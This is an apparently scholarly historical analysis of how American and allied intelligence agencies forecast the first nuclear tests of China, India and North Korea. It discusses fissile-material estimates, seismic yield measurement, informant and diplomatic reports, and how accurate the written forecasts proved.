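Within about two weeks, the agencies knew that their explanation of the Chinese programme was wrong, but they did not know what to replace it with. Hughes (1964), the head of INR, set out the possibilities in *The Chinese Test*, a report he sent to Rusk on 2 November. He disclosed that photographs from September 1963 had shown a plant at Lanzhou that looked "complete and ready to go". Analysts had nevertheless judged that it was not operating, for reasons that seemed just as good at the time. Most experts had also believed that a single building could not produce weapons-grade uranium.

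Those experts had since reconsidered Lanzhou and proposed ways the one building might have produced the uranium. Hughes called these "feasible but only just feasible", because they assumed that the plant had been running for only about a year and there seemed to be no room for the necessary equipment. He found the alternatives no better. The Soviet Union might have given China the uranium before the two fell out, but China had publicly accused Moscow of refusing to supply a sample bomb, which was hard to understand if Moscow had supplied the most important part of one. A second diffusion plant would have needed about 100 megawatts of electricity, which seemed too much for the Chinese grid as the Americans understood it. A plant that separated uranium with magnets could have escaped notice, but the method is expensive and suits only small amounts.

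If the uranium was a Soviet gift, China might have had enough for only one or two bombs, but if it came from an undiscovered plant, China could soon have had a formidable arsenal. Hughes did not expect to find out quickly which was true.

Later in November, the Defense Intelligence Agency leaned towards Lanzhou as the source of the uranium. It thought the Chinese might have worked in batches, passing the same uranium through the plant more than once, which could have yielded between 20 and about 100 kilograms a year. The debris had corrected the analysts about the first bomb, but the agency still wrongly believed that the building at Baotou was a reactor, and it thought a plutonium device might be ready at any time.

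In February 1965 the agencies agreed on another explanation, in an estimate that the State Department has since published. They thought it most likely that Lanzhou had partly enriched the uranium and that a magnetic plant had completed the enrichment, though nobody had found such a plant. Western experts became convinced that the uranium came from Lanzhou only after China's second test, in May 1965, according to a newspaper report from that September in the archive Papers Past. Burr leaves open whether an early Chinese centrifuge programme contributed anything, but Zhang's account of Lanzhou does not require centrifuges.

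### India's known reactor and missing statistics

Canada had supplied India's CIRUS reactor and knew its design, so nobody had to guess its power from photographs. It was a 40-megawatt reactor that could make about 9 kilograms of plutonium a year if it ran well.

Outsiders could not work out for themselves how well CIRUS ran or how long each load of fuel stayed inside. The time inside matters because operators who want plutonium for bombs take the fuel out early, before too much of the plutonium turns into heavier isotopes that make a bomb harder to design. Canadian officials noticed a blackout on the production statistics, which would have helped answer both questions. The blackout was a reason for suspicion, since a government setting plutonium aside for a device would want to hide the figures. But nuclear agencies also keep figures secret out of habit, and Canada had no inspectors at CIRUS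 who could have found out which explanation was right.

The missing numbers made little difference to the estimate of what India could do. Even if CIRUS had managed only a third of its potential output from 1964, when India opened its plant for separating plutonium, it would have made about 30 kilograms of plutonium by 1974, several times what one device needs. The agreed view was that India could build a device within about a year if its leaders decided to. Errors mattered more for China, where a mistake of a few months in a reactor's start date could move the forecast from one year to the next.

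### How much plutonium North Korea had

North Korea's plutonium came from a single reactor at Yongbyon, which held about 50 tonnes of fuel. In *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test*, Jungmin Kang and Peter Hayes estimated that each tonne would have produced 100 to 150 megawatt-days of heat after one year in the reactor, and 300 to 600 after three or four. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, a full load would contain 4.5 to 7 kilograms after one year, in line with the usual figure of about 6, and 13.5 to 27 kilograms after three or four.

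That wide range becomes wider when analysts convert it into bombs. At 6 kilograms per bomb, such a load is enough for two to four. At 4 kilograms, which a more skilled designer might manage, it is enough for three to six. Squassoni reported six or eight bombs on top of the older estimate of one or two. To make those six or eight from 27 kilograms, North Korea would have had to use only about 3.5 to 4.5 kilograms in each. The fuel may have contained somewhat more than 27 kilograms of plutonium, since some of the fuel could have spent longer in the reactor, but nobody outside the country could measure the amount.

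The larger estimates also assumed that North Korea had separated the plutonium. Inspectors had monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods, roughly one full reactor load, until the government expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002. North Korea said that it finished reprocessing the rods by the end of June 2003. If that was true, its stock of usable plutonium had grown several times over in six months. If it had reprocessed only some of them, the true figure lay between the old estimate and the new one. The estimates before the test therefore ran from one or two bombs to about ten, depending on which claims an analyst accepted.

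### Measuring an underground test

Outsiders estimate the size of an underground nuclear test mainly from the shock it sends through the ground. Kang and Hayes used a formula for tests in hard rock, in which the magnitude of the shock equals 4.262 plus 0.973 times the base-10 logarithm of the yield in kilotons. The United States Geological Survey measured North Korea's test at magnitude 4.2, which corresponds to about 0.9 kilotons, and the organisation that monitors the test ban treaty measured it at 4.0, which corresponds to about 0.5 kilotons. A test of 4 kilotons, the size North Korea had reportedly told China to expect, should have registered at about 4.8.

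The formula depends heavily on the rock around the bomb. The Washington Times (2006) reported on 12 October that American officials put the yield at 0.2 kilotons. It also gave the magnitude as 4.2, for which the formula gives a yield more than four times as large. The officials' working assumption was that North Korea had tried to explode a plutonium device and had largely failed. But they were still considering whether an underground cavern had muffled a larger explosion, or whether North Korea had passed off ordinary explosives as a nuclear test. Aircraft had not yet found any radioactive particles, and the officials warned that a partly successful test would remain possible even if none turned up.

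On 16 October the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies confirmed that the explosion was nuclear, with a yield of less than a kiloton. Its *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2006) reported radioactive debris in air samples collected on 11 October. The aircraft had therefore collected the evidence a day before the newspaper reported that nobody had found any, and laboratory work presumably caused the delay.

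The statement did not name the material. Kang and Hayes thought the debris included radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak out through rock because it hardly reacts with anything. Xenon collected within days, before it decays, is good evidence of a nuclear explosion, but it is a poor guide to the yield because nobody knows what share of it escaped. Kang and Hayes thought the device had almost certainly used plutonium, and officials reportedly said the same to The New York Times. But they doubted that the United States had collected any plutonium from such a small, deeply buried explosion. A sample would have helped to show how large the explosion was or when the reactor had made the plutonium.

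The low yield did not reveal much about North Korea's stock either. Its engineers might have used a full core but shaped or timed the explosives badly, so that the chain reaction stopped early. Or they might have used less plutonium on purpose, to save material or to test a warhead small enough for a missile, which would have left the country with more plutonium than an outsider would assume.

The yield of India's test remains in dispute. Kang and Hayes list it as 12 kilotons, the middle of the range Indian officials claimed. Their formula predicts a magnitude of about 5.3 for an explosion of that size, but foreign seismographs recorded about 4.9 or 5.0, which corresponds to between 4.5 and 6 kilotons. The true yield would be higher than that if the rock at Pokhran carried the shock less well than the hard rock for which the formula works, as it may have. India could have settled the argument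 by publishing its own measurements from close to the shaft.

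## What informants, diplomats and visiting scientists reported

American officials also collected reports from secret informants, foreign diplomats and scientists who had visited the laboratories, because photographs and seismographs could not show what a government had decided. The most promising sources were in the countries that had helped the programmes, because their engineers had worked in the plants and knew the people in charge. These former partners knew more than other outsiders about what China and India could build, but they were not much better at predicting when either country would test.

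### The Soviet ambassador's answer

On 11 September 1964 Llewellyn Thompson, a former American ambassador to Moscow, asked the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, when his government expected China to test. Dobrynin answered at once that it could happen at almost any time, according to Burr. Rusk told McCone the next day. McCone noted that this differed from what the Soviet foreign minister had told Rusk, and from what Khrushchev had told the American diplomat Averell Harriman "a few months or a year ago". Taiwan Today reported that in July 1963 Harriman had publicly discounted a Chinese prediction that they would soon have nuclear weapons, because Khrushchev thought it would take them a long time.

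McCone, who had clandestine reports of his own, already expected an early test, but the CIA's analysts did not. In the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1964) of 19 September, they doubted the Soviet view because the August estimate was that China lacked the fissile material, and because the Soviets themselves had said they had not been well informed about the Chinese programme since 1960. The CIA's *The President's Intelligence Review 16-18 September 1964* (1964) gave President Johnson the same warning about Soviet information, and added that before 1960 this information had been "both detailed and up to date".

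It was reasonable to doubt Dobrynin's date, because the last Soviet specialists had left China four years earlier and he did not explain how his government had arrived at its view. But what the Soviets had learned before 1960 was still useful. Their engineers had designed the diffusion plant at Lanzhou and knew what it was supposed to produce, which the Americans had misjudged. The CIA's analysts doubted the Soviet view because it conflicted with the American calculation about plutonium, but the conflict was also a reason to check that calculation. Chamberlain's office reported the result of its check only on the eve of the test, and even then he allowed for a wait of up to six to eight months.

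The analysts also had a hint that Soviet leaders believed what Dobrynin had said. In mid-September Khrushchev boasted to a group of Japanese politicians about a terrible new weapon. The CIA suggested to the President that Khrushchev might be trying to blunt the impact of a Chinese announcement he expected soon.

Soviet statements were not always so helpful. In March 1963 the CIA circulated a statement, apparently from a Soviet official, that China would have a "plutonium weapon" in a few years and that Soviet help had not covered how to build a diffusion plant. Both parts were misleading. Khrushchev had agreed in 1957 to supply enrichment equipment, and Soviet engineers had worked at Lanzhou until 1960. The official may not have known this, or he may have wanted to hide it, because Moscow maintained that its help to China had been for peaceful uses only. Either way, the statement reinforced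 the Americans' biggest mistake. In October 1964, shortly before he lost power, Khrushchev told foreign visitors that the Chinese were behind schedule even though the Soviet Union had given them the information and materials they needed for a test. Rusk protested to Dobrynin that this contradicted the earlier assurances.

Soviet officials had a motive for playing down the Chinese programme. Hughes (1963) judged in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* that the Soviet leadership was clearly against a Chinese bomb, and a bomb made with Soviet help would have been embarrassing. On 25 September 1964 Dobrynin told McGeorge Bundy, the President's national security adviser, that Chinese nuclear weapons would have no importance against either of their countries. On 20 October, four days after the test, he said that China would need some time to become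 a nuclear power, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1964). His remark to Thompson did not play down the programme, which made it more credible. But it was vague, and would have been just as true if China had tested in December.

### What Chinese leaders told other governments

The most precise forecast came from the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai. On a visit to West Africa early in 1964, he told the president of Mali, Modibo Keita, that China would test an atomic device in October, and asked for his political support when it did. According to Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, the CIA obtained a report of the conversation, and Allen Whiting, INR's China specialist, read it in early September. Whiting was also convinced that China would not have built the tower at Lop Nur unless it planned to use it soon. He used this and other evidence to persuade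 Rusk to make the announcement of 29 September.

Zhou had a reason to tell Keita the truth about the date, because he wanted an ally who was ready to defend China as soon as the test took place. But the story depends on what Whiting remembered in an interview 32 years later, and the CIA's report of the conversation is not public. Lanzhou had only just begun to make weapons-grade uranium in early 1964, so the date Zhou gave Keita was a target that China's engineers might well have missed.

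Other reports from Chinese sources were less exact. Early in 1964 the CIA reported that Chinese officials had said the first test would "definitely" take place that year, but State Department planners still thought nobody really knew the date. A member of a Malian delegation that had visited China gave the date as 1 October, China's national day, and Whiting settled on that day too. On 30 September INR told Rusk's staff meeting that the intelligence agencies did not believe it, and no test took place the next day.

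In October China gave out several versions of when it would test. On 9 October INR reported that China was telling people it would explode a bomb "either before or after the end of October". On the same day The New York Times reported from Paris that China had told Guinea, Mali, Cambodia and Burma, among others, to expect the test some time after the end of the month, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *China Leaks News Of Bomb Test*. By 12 October, four days before the test, Beijing was denying that it had said anything of the kind.

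China's leaders had good reason to be vague about the day of the test. They wanted credit in Africa and Asia, but a firm date would have helped the Americans watch the test or interfere with it. The reports conflicted on the day, but nearly all of them pointed to the autumn of 1964. An analyst who had relied only on that agreement would have done better than the formal estimate.

### The Indian reports of January 1972

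As far as the American records show, India's leaders told no friendly government about their test in advance. But around the end of 1971, secret sources began telling American intelligence that India planned to test. Some expected a test in January 1972 and some later that year, while others reported only that the government had begun a programme to test a "peaceful nuclear explosive", according to the National Security Archive. At least one source, apparently working for the CIA, had a connection with the prime minister's secretariat.

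On 6 January the State Department asked its embassy in New Delhi what it made of these reports. The embassy thought a test in the coming weeks unlikely but saw "straws" that pointed to one later, such as the Indian government's public statement that it was studying how to test safely underground. INR had meanwhile warned that India could use an abandoned mine or a similar site, which would be hard to find, and that American agencies were making only a modest effort to look. In February INR called it "entirely possible" that India had already assembled a device. INR still thought India was unlikely to decide to test for some months and might not do so for several years, partly because India knew that a test would endanger its foreign aid.

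The sources were wrong about the dates, since India did not test in 1972, but they may have been reporting real discussions within the government. If Perkovich is correct that support for a device had solidified by late 1971, someone close to the prime minister could well have heard talk of a test and passed it on as a plan. Informants often hear about a real discussion before anyone has set a date. The reports led to a review of India's intentions, followed by the special estimate of August 1972.

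By January 1974, four months before India's test, the rumours had stopped. The embassy noted this and judged an early test less likely than in previous years, mainly because of India's economic problems. It admitted that it knew little about the debate inside the government. The rumours may have stopped because Gandhi had decided to test and given the order to a small group, leaving fewer people who could leak than when the government was still arguing.

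### Canada's two opinions

Canada knew India's nuclear establishment better than any other Western government did. It had supplied the CIRUS reactor, and its officials had worked with their Indian counterparts for more than 15 years. In early 1972 American diplomats in Ottawa interviewed James Lorne Gray, the head of Canada's atomic energy organisation, who had just been to India. He had spoken to Homi Sethna, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, and was sure that Sethna opposed a test. Gray said there was "no chance" of one while Sethna and Indira Gandhi were in office. He thought India would need three or four years to prepare.

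Other Canadian officials told Miller Hudson, the embassy's science attaché, that India could produce a device within a year. They based this on its ability to make weapons-grade plutonium. Hudson trusted their judgement more than Gray's. A week later he reported to Washington that Sethna combined "guile" with technical skill and could easily have misled his Canadian friend. The embassy concluded that India faced no technical or financial obstacle.

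Gray was wrong about the test and overestimated how long it would take to prepare, but he did say that Sethna would "undoubtedly" be in charge if India decided to go ahead. On Perkovich's dates, preparation took about two years, roughly halfway between the two Canadian estimates, although India might have been faster if Gandhi had been in a hurry.

The Canadian government's official view lay between Gray's and that of his colleagues. It had no evidence that India intended to test and thought the Indians were keeping their options open. Its diplomats said India could not possibly go ahead without giving some sign of its intentions. This assumption was the most damaging mistake, because it encouraged people to treat a lack of evidence as reassuring. INR had written two months earlier that India might well succeed in hiding its preparations. The British also saw no evidence of a decision. Britain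 and Canada had no information that Washington lacked, so their agreement added little.

In April 1972 the Canadian embassy asked to see the American reports of an imminent test. The State Department refused, but told the Canadians that the reports were numerous, consistent and apparently reliable enough to prompt a review. The two governments therefore never compared their evidence. Canadian engineers might have been able to judge whether an informant's account made technical sense, and a report from the prime minister's office might have made Canadian officials less willing to rely on Sethna.

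Hungarian diplomatic files show that Moscow tried to discourage India before the test, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials must have thought a test was a serious possibility, but they may or may not have had more specific information than the Americans did.

### Murata and Pinajian

In June 1972 the State Department asked a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, for his government's view of India's plans. He replied that India had decided to test, for prestige and as a warning to others, and could do so at any time. He said the test would take place in the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. He was right about the place and nearly right about the decision, because the Indians had begun building the components a few weeks earlier.

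American diplomats in Geneva and Tokyo then checked what Murata had said. The replies raised doubts, and Washington discounted the report because it did not represent an official view of the Japanese foreign ministry. That was a fair reason to doubt that Japan's government believed the report, but it had no bearing on whether the report was true. The diplomats do not seem to have established where Murata got his information. The cable from Geneva concerned conversations between Japanese and Pakistani officials, so he may have heard it from Pakistan, which had an interest in alarming others about India but also a strong motive to find out what India was doing.

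Unlike the others, his report named a place that someone could check. A single search would not have been conclusive, because the Thar covers about 77,000 square miles and India had probably not dug its shaft by June 1972. But the report gave the Americans a reason to photograph the desert regularly and have interpreters compare the pictures, though nobody requested this.

John Pinajian, a physicist from the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, represented the United States Atomic Energy Commission in India. In the spring of 1973 he wanted to carry out an experiment at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, where India kept its plutonium. India's own Atomic Energy Commission had approved the experiment, but the centre's director, Raja Ramanna, kept turning him away. Pinajian told the American consul in Bombay that this and other signs suggested that India "may well have decided" to test. In his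 report of April 1973, the consul called this view "subjective and impressionistic", but he agreed that the Indians did not want an American looking around in case he found out too much.

A month later Pinajian got into part of the centre and noticed that the staff responsible for experimental work were missing. By then another Indian institute was helping him with his experiment, which may have made him less suspicious. The Secretary of State, William Rogers, knew of the report and asked for more information, but nobody followed it up effectively, according to the official post-mortem.

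Pinajian was right to suspect Ramanna, who was directing the work on the device. It is harder to judge whether Pinajian had enough evidence. A laboratory can refuse a foreign visitor for many reasons, and relations between India and the United States had been bitter since the war of 1971. The embassy could have made the refusal more informative by asking American scientists how the centre had treated them before 1972. The missing staff were better evidence, because a dislike of Americans would not explain why Indian scientists had left their own laboratory, although a conference or a project elsewhere might have.

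### Hecker at Yongbyon

Unlike India, which kept an American scientist out, North Korea invited one to Yongbyon in January 2004 as part of a small, unofficial American delegation. He was Siegfried Hecker, a specialist in plutonium metal who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. Hecker described the visit to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee two weeks later.

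Hecker saw that the small reactor was running and therefore making new plutonium. He then visited the pool where inspectors had monitored the 8,000 used fuel rods until the end of 2002. Many of the canisters were open and empty. When he asked about the closed ones, his hosts let him choose one to check, and it was empty too. The firmest finding of the visit was that North Korea had moved the rods, which Hecker could see for himself.

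He could confirm less at the reprocessing plant. Its staff answered his technical questions well and repeated their government's claim to have processed all the rods. But the plant was not running, and he saw it only from a corridor, through shielded windows. He concluded that they had the equipment and skill to process the rods, but he could not tell whether they had done so.

His hosts then brought in a box with two glass jars, one holding powder and the other a thin piece of metal that they said was about 200 grams of plutonium from the new batch. Hecker held the metal in its jar. It was heavy for its size and warm in an unheated building, which was consistent with plutonium, since plutonium gives off heat as it decays. He told the senators that he would need further measurements to be certain. Even proof that it was plutonium would not have told him when North Korea had separated it.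 A laboratory can work out the date by measuring americium, an element that builds up after separation as one form of plutonium decays. The date mattered because an old piece could have come from the one or two bombs' worth of plutonium that analysts had for years believed North Korea had.

North Korean officials told Hecker that he had now seen their "deterrent". He answered that a deterrent also requires a working device and a means of delivering it, and that he had seen neither, nor met anyone who worked on them. Officials also told the delegation that North Korea had no programme to enrich uranium. In November 2010 they showed Hecker a modern hall at Yongbyon that they said contained 2,000 centrifuges. He concluded that work on this scale must have begun long before.

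The North Koreans wanted Hecker to report that they had plutonium because Americans would believe him. Their motive did not make his findings wrong, but he saw only the part of the programme that they wanted to advertise. An analyst who assumed he had seen all of it would have missed the uranium enrichment.

### North Korea's announcements and its notice to China

North Korean negotiators privately told an American envoy in April 2003 that their country had nuclear weapons, and the foreign ministry said so publicly on 10 February 2005 while withdrawing from talks with the United States, China and three other countries. Foreign governments could not check the claim, and North Korea had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since a country thought to have the bomb is safer from attack and can ask for more in negotiations. The 2006 test only partly supported the claim because its yield was low.

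On 3 October 2006 North Korea's foreign ministry said that the country would carry out a nuclear test in the future, under conditions in which safety was guaranteed. Having said this publicly, the government would have looked weak if it had not gone ahead. In the spring of 2005, when satellites showed a lot of activity near Kilju, it had announced that it possessed weapons but not that it would test one. The public statements were therefore a better guide than the digging to whether it would test, though nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

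According to press reports at the time, officials in Beijing received only about 20 minutes' notice on the morning of 9 October, even though China was North Korea's only formal ally, its main supplier of fuel and the host of the talks. They passed the news to the American embassy but had too little time to dissuade North Korea. The Chinese foreign ministry publicly accused North Korea of acting "brazenly", a word it had seldom used about a friendly country.

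### What personal access was good for

Access was most useful when visitors could check something for themselves. Hecker's hosts could choose which buildings to show him, but they could not have shown him an empty pool without moving the rods. Gray had better access to India's nuclear leadership than Murata or Pinajian did, but his report was the least accurate, because it conveyed only his impression of Sethna's opinion. Sethna may have deceived him. But even if Sethna honestly opposed a test in early 1972, he could have changed his mind or followed Gandhi's orders. The decision was hers, so Gray's friendship with Sethna was a poor guide to what she would do.

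The usefulness of a former partner's information also depends on what it is asked. In 1964 the Soviet Union still knew the Lanzhou plant well, because the building and its purpose had not changed, but its knowledge of China's timetable had been out of date since 1960. American officials asked Dobrynin about the test date. It would have been more useful to ask what Lanzhou could produce, although an honest answer would have required Moscow to admit how much help it had given.

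## Written forecasts for China and India compared with what happened

Analysts in Washington and London wrote judgements for ministers based on photographs, plutonium estimates and reports from abroad. Their judgements on China usually included a date for the first test, while those on India mostly described what the country could do without predicting when it would test.

### China, 1960 to 1964

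The wording of the early forecasts comes from Burr. None of the forecasts included numerical odds, so the third column is a rough translation of their wording.

| Date | Forecast | Implied odds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | CIA and INR: China needs "special facilities" to make bomb material but could "eventually" build a weapon alone | No date quoted | Right about ability |
| April 1962 | All agencies: possible by early 1963, but more likely "delayed beyond 1963", perhaps by several years | 20–30% by the end of 1963 | No test in 1963 |
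| December 1962 | Draft estimate, never issued: possible in 1963, more likely "some years later" | Under 50% for 1963 | Test 22 months later |
| December 1962 | Air Force dissent: "likely" in 1963–1964 | 65–80% | Right |
| July 1963 | All agencies: early 1964 at the earliest, late 1964 or 1965 with normal difficulties | Most likely late 1964 or 1965 | Right date, wrong material |
| 26 August 1964 | All agencies: "on balance", after the end of 1964 | 25–40% for a test in 1964 | Test seven weeks later |
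| September 1964 | Allen Whiting of INR: 1 October | Over 50% | 15 days too early |
| 29 September 1964 | Rusk, in public: "might occur in the near future" | None | Test 17 days later |
| 15 October 1964 | CIA scientific intelligence: "at any time", and within six to eight months | Near certain by June 1965 | Test the next day |

In April 1962 the agencies gave the earliest date China could test and a later date they thought likely. People who passed the estimate on did not always distinguish between the two dates. On 1 May 1963 an INR official told Rusk's staff meeting that the reactor at Baotou confirmed existing estimates that China would be "capable" of a small explosion by the end of the year. The agencies had thought a test that year unlikely, but anyone who heard only the briefing could have expected one within eight months.

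The July 1963 estimate gave the most accurate date for China's first test of any that the agencies agreed on. According to Ewing, the INR analyst who complained about the "saving" paragraph, the estimate gave "the most optimistic plausible view" of China's progress, and most of the agencies' representatives privately expected slower work. The forecast would have been less accurate if they had written down what they expected.

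The date was also right by accident, because the estimate, which the State Department later published, relied on a plutonium reactor that did not exist. When the agencies studied the supposed reactor more carefully a year later, their forecast became less accurate.

### The August 1964 estimate

By August 1964 the agencies had evidence for two different dates for China's first test. The test site at Lop Nur would be ready by about October, but they estimated that Baotou could not supply enough plutonium before mid-1965. They gave more weight to the plutonium estimate, and attributed the early preparation of the site to Lop Nur's remoteness and the uneven progress of Chinese projects.

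In the estimate, the CIA and its partners wrote that the evidence did "not permit a very confident estimate" and that a test before the end of the year "cannot be ruled out". They also thought the Soviet Union had never given China appreciable amounts of bomb material and almost certainly would not start.

The weight an analyst should have given the test site depends on two guesses. Suppose that before seeing the August photographs he put the chance that China had enough material for a test in 1964 at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. If he thought China was five times as likely to be finishing the site that summer with the material as without it, the odds would rise to 5 to 4, or about 56 per cent in favour of a test that year. If he thought it only twice as likely, the odds would rise to 2 to 4, or 33 per cent, which is close to the agencies' final judgement.

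Their points about remoteness and uneven projects amounted to reasonable arguments for the lower multiple. The starting figure was weaker, because the agencies had not photographed many of the possible reactor sites and had dismissed Lanzhou, the real source of the material, as unfinished.

It is unclear whether the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran America's plutonium reactors, endorsed the argument. The CIA's cover sheet lists both the commission's and the FBI's representatives as abstaining because the subject was outside their jurisdiction. The State Department's published version lists only the FBI as abstaining.

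### Whiting, McCone and the CIA's analysts

INR's director had concurred in the August estimate, so the later argument was not simply between the State Department and the CIA. Whiting and McCone were the officials who expected an early test, and most of McCone's own analysts at the CIA disagreed with him. On 19 September they still held that the "weight" of the evidence pointed to a test "after 1964", unless China had "an undiscovered reactor".

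The CIA's analysts wanted to know where the material was coming from before they would forecast a test, and the only source they thought could be ready in time was another reactor. Whiting based his forecast on what the Chinese were doing and telling their friends. The mistake about Lanzhou did not affect him because he did not need to know how they had made the material, but his forecast could still have been wrong if Chinese plans had slipped.

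On 26 September Walt Rostow, head of the State Department's policy planning staff, wrote to Rusk about how to handle a Chinese test. Some officials thought it might come on 1 October, and Rostow wanted the whole government to describe it in the same terms. He was worried about the Pentagon, where an assistant secretary wanted embassies and commanders to call China's growing stockpile "an ever-increasing threat to the freedom and security of all nations".

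Rusk's announcement three days later was calmer. He told reporters that an explosion might occur soon, that the United States would announce it when it did, and that American military planning had already taken it into account. His press secretary added anonymously that it could happen "at any time". These statements were consistent with the August estimate, since the agencies had not ruled out a test in 1964. Rusk gave no date, so Whiting's mistake about 1 October did not make the announcement wrong.

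On 15 October Chamberlain's office withdrew the August judgement in a memorandum to the CIA's deputy director. The office was still wrong about the bomb material, and repeated that the uranium plant at Lanzhou was too incomplete to contribute. The CIA planned to send a correction the following week to everyone who had a copy of the August estimate, and the agencies had scheduled a fuller estimate of the Chinese programme for October. China tested on the 16th, when the August estimate was still the agencies' agreed view.

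### In what sense the forecast was accurate

American officials were right for years that China wanted a bomb and could build one without Soviet help, and they were right about when the test site would be ready. Rusk and McCone read the estimate, thought a test might come sooner, and warned the public and the allies in time. If "forecast" means what the responsible officials expected and acted on, they forecast China's test well.

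The agencies' formal judgement was less accurate. One way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25. If "on balance" left a 30 per cent chance of a test in 1964, the August estimate scores 0.49. The Air Force dissent, read as 75 per cent, scores about 0.06.

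That comparison makes the Air Force look better than it should, because its forecast covered two full years, while the August estimate covered about four months. The Air Force also tended to expect Chinese weapons early. Two weeks after the test, McCone was concerned about its view that China was about to be able to deliver them by missile, which he thought exaggerated. A service that usually expects threats soon will sometimes be the only one to get a date right, so other agencies have some reason to discount its success.

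A reader who had to choose between preparing for a test that autumn and waiting would have taken the estimate as advice to wait. The agencies did write that the test "may occur during this period", but if that sentence counts as a successful forecast, no result could have proved the estimate wrong.

### India, 1964 to 1974

Forecasts about India began with an overestimate. Days after China's test, American agencies judged the chances "better than even" that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years, according to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German assessments. India did not commit to an arsenal until the 1980s. The British wording in the table comes from the same study, and most of the American wording comes from the National Security Archive.

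| Date | Forecast | Implied odds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | American agencies: "better than even" that India will decide on weapons within a few years | Over 50% | No such decision until the 1980s |
| 1969 | JIC: a weapons programme is "unlikely" within five years; six months' warning of an atmospheric test | 10–30% | Right about weapons; no warning of the test |
| January 1972 | INR: an effort to hide test preparations "may well succeed" | 50% or more, if India tried | Right |
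| February 1972 | INR: a decision to test is "unlikely in the next few months", perhaps not for several years | 10–30% in the short term | Work on components began that spring |
| August 1972 | American agencies: "roughly even" that India will test in the next several years | 50% | Test 21 months later |
| December 1973 | JIC: India "may develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes" | None | Right, without a date |
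| January 1974 | American embassy: an early test is less likely than in previous years | Lower than before | Test four months later |

In the first of two papers it wrote in 1969, the JIC predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India tested five years and four months later. In the second, the JIC promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer warning of a "full-scale" underground one. But it added that India could, at short notice, carry out a test meant only to demonstrate its ability, and could probably hide the preparations for some time.

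India's 1974 test was of that kind, so the British had foreseen how their promise would fail. But a minister who remembered only the six months would have felt safe. The British forecast about weapons was literally correct, since India exploded one device, called it peaceful and did not go on to build a stockpile. In 1974, though, the question of weapons mattered less than whether there would be an explosion at all.

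By December 1973 the JIC was asking a better question, whether India might test a device without deciding to build weapons. It judged India "very well placed" to make and test a simple device, thought a decision to build weapons unlikely without a new threat from China or Pakistan, and allowed for a peaceful explosion that would show India could build a weapon. This was a good description of what India did five months later. But the assessment gave no odds or date for a test, so it gave ministers no reason to act that winter.

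INR's most useful forecast was its January 1972 warning that, because of concealment, a lack of evidence in American intelligence would mean little. A month later, INR was less successful in forecasting India's decision, partly because it gave too much weight to foreign aid.

The agencies took a different view of aid in the special estimate of August 1972. India was by then spending more than half of what it received on repaying old loans, so the threat of losing aid had less force. The agencies named prestige abroad and popularity at home as the "strongest factors" in favour of a test. They wrote that India's choice at any moment would lie "between yes versus not now", and judged the odds "high" that it would eventually join the nuclear powers.

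Some later accounts, including the National Security Archive's summary, describe "roughly even" as the chance that India had already decided to test. In the estimate itself, it is the chance that India would set off a device "during the next several years". The State Department attached the text of the estimate to Sisco (1972), *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*, a briefing paper by Joseph Sisco, the head of its bureau for the Near East and South Asia.

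If the forecast's "several years" meant four, and the risk was the same in every month, an even chance over the whole period implies a chance of about 27 per cent for the 21 months before India tested, and between 1 and 2 per cent for any given month. If it meant three years, the chance over the 21 months was about a third. The forecast described a real risk fairly, but it would never have caused alarm in a particular week. The official post-mortem later argued that the evidence had justified odds of 60–40 in favour of a decision to test. Those odds would have been closer, but it is hard to see what anyone would have done differently because of them.

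After August 1972 the agencies needed to revise the odds of an Indian test as evidence arrived, but the only revision on record before the test lowered them. In January 1974 the embassy in New Delhi concluded in a cable that India's worsening economy made an early test less likely. A former CIA deputy director for intelligence was among the officials who approved it. On 18 May, the day of the test, the embassy told Washington that the government's reasons included a need to offset "gloom" at home.

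In January, economic hardship had thus been a reason to doubt that India would test, and in May it helped to explain why India had. Hardship could have either effect, because a poor government has less to spend and more need of aid, but also more need of a popular success. The agencies had noted in 1972 that a test would be extremely popular. In any case, officials in Washington thought in 1972 that even a rudimentary weapons programme would cost India only $10 million to $20 million a year. The embassy knew so little about the debate inside the government that it had little reason to lower the odds of a test because of the economy.

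### What governments did with the warning

Kennedy's government began to think about attacking China's nuclear sites well before it had a firm date for a test. In June 1963 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told a White House meeting that if Washington and Moscow worked together, the Chinese "could be handled", even if that took an "accidental drop" on their facilities. In November the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was dissatisfied with his staff's air plan for China. The Pentagon then asked McCone to consider what covert action might do.

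Robert Johnson, the State Department's leading expert on the Chinese programme, argued in the April 1964 paper that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. He expected most of Asia to see an attack as provocative, and thought Chinese propaganda could present it as an attempt to keep non-white countries militarily inferior. He accepted a strike only if China attacked an American ally in East Asia.

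A better forecast of the test date would not have changed these arguments, but more complete intelligence might have eased Johnson's other fear, that bombers would miss unknown plants. He was right to worry, because planners using that year's estimates would have treated Baotou as the source of the bomb material, and China already had enough enriched uranium for its first core by May.

Warning was more useful for preparing other countries. Johnson had recommended in October 1963 that the government keep its reaction "low key", to avoid exaggerating the test's importance, and reassure its Asian allies in advance. When news of the explosion arrived, the department wrote a paper restating its view that a first Chinese device would not change the military balance in East Asia, and President Johnson issued a calm statement the same day. A week later a State Department official reported "no panic"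 in East Asia except in Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek's government wanted American support for an attack on the mainland before China could build up an arsenal.

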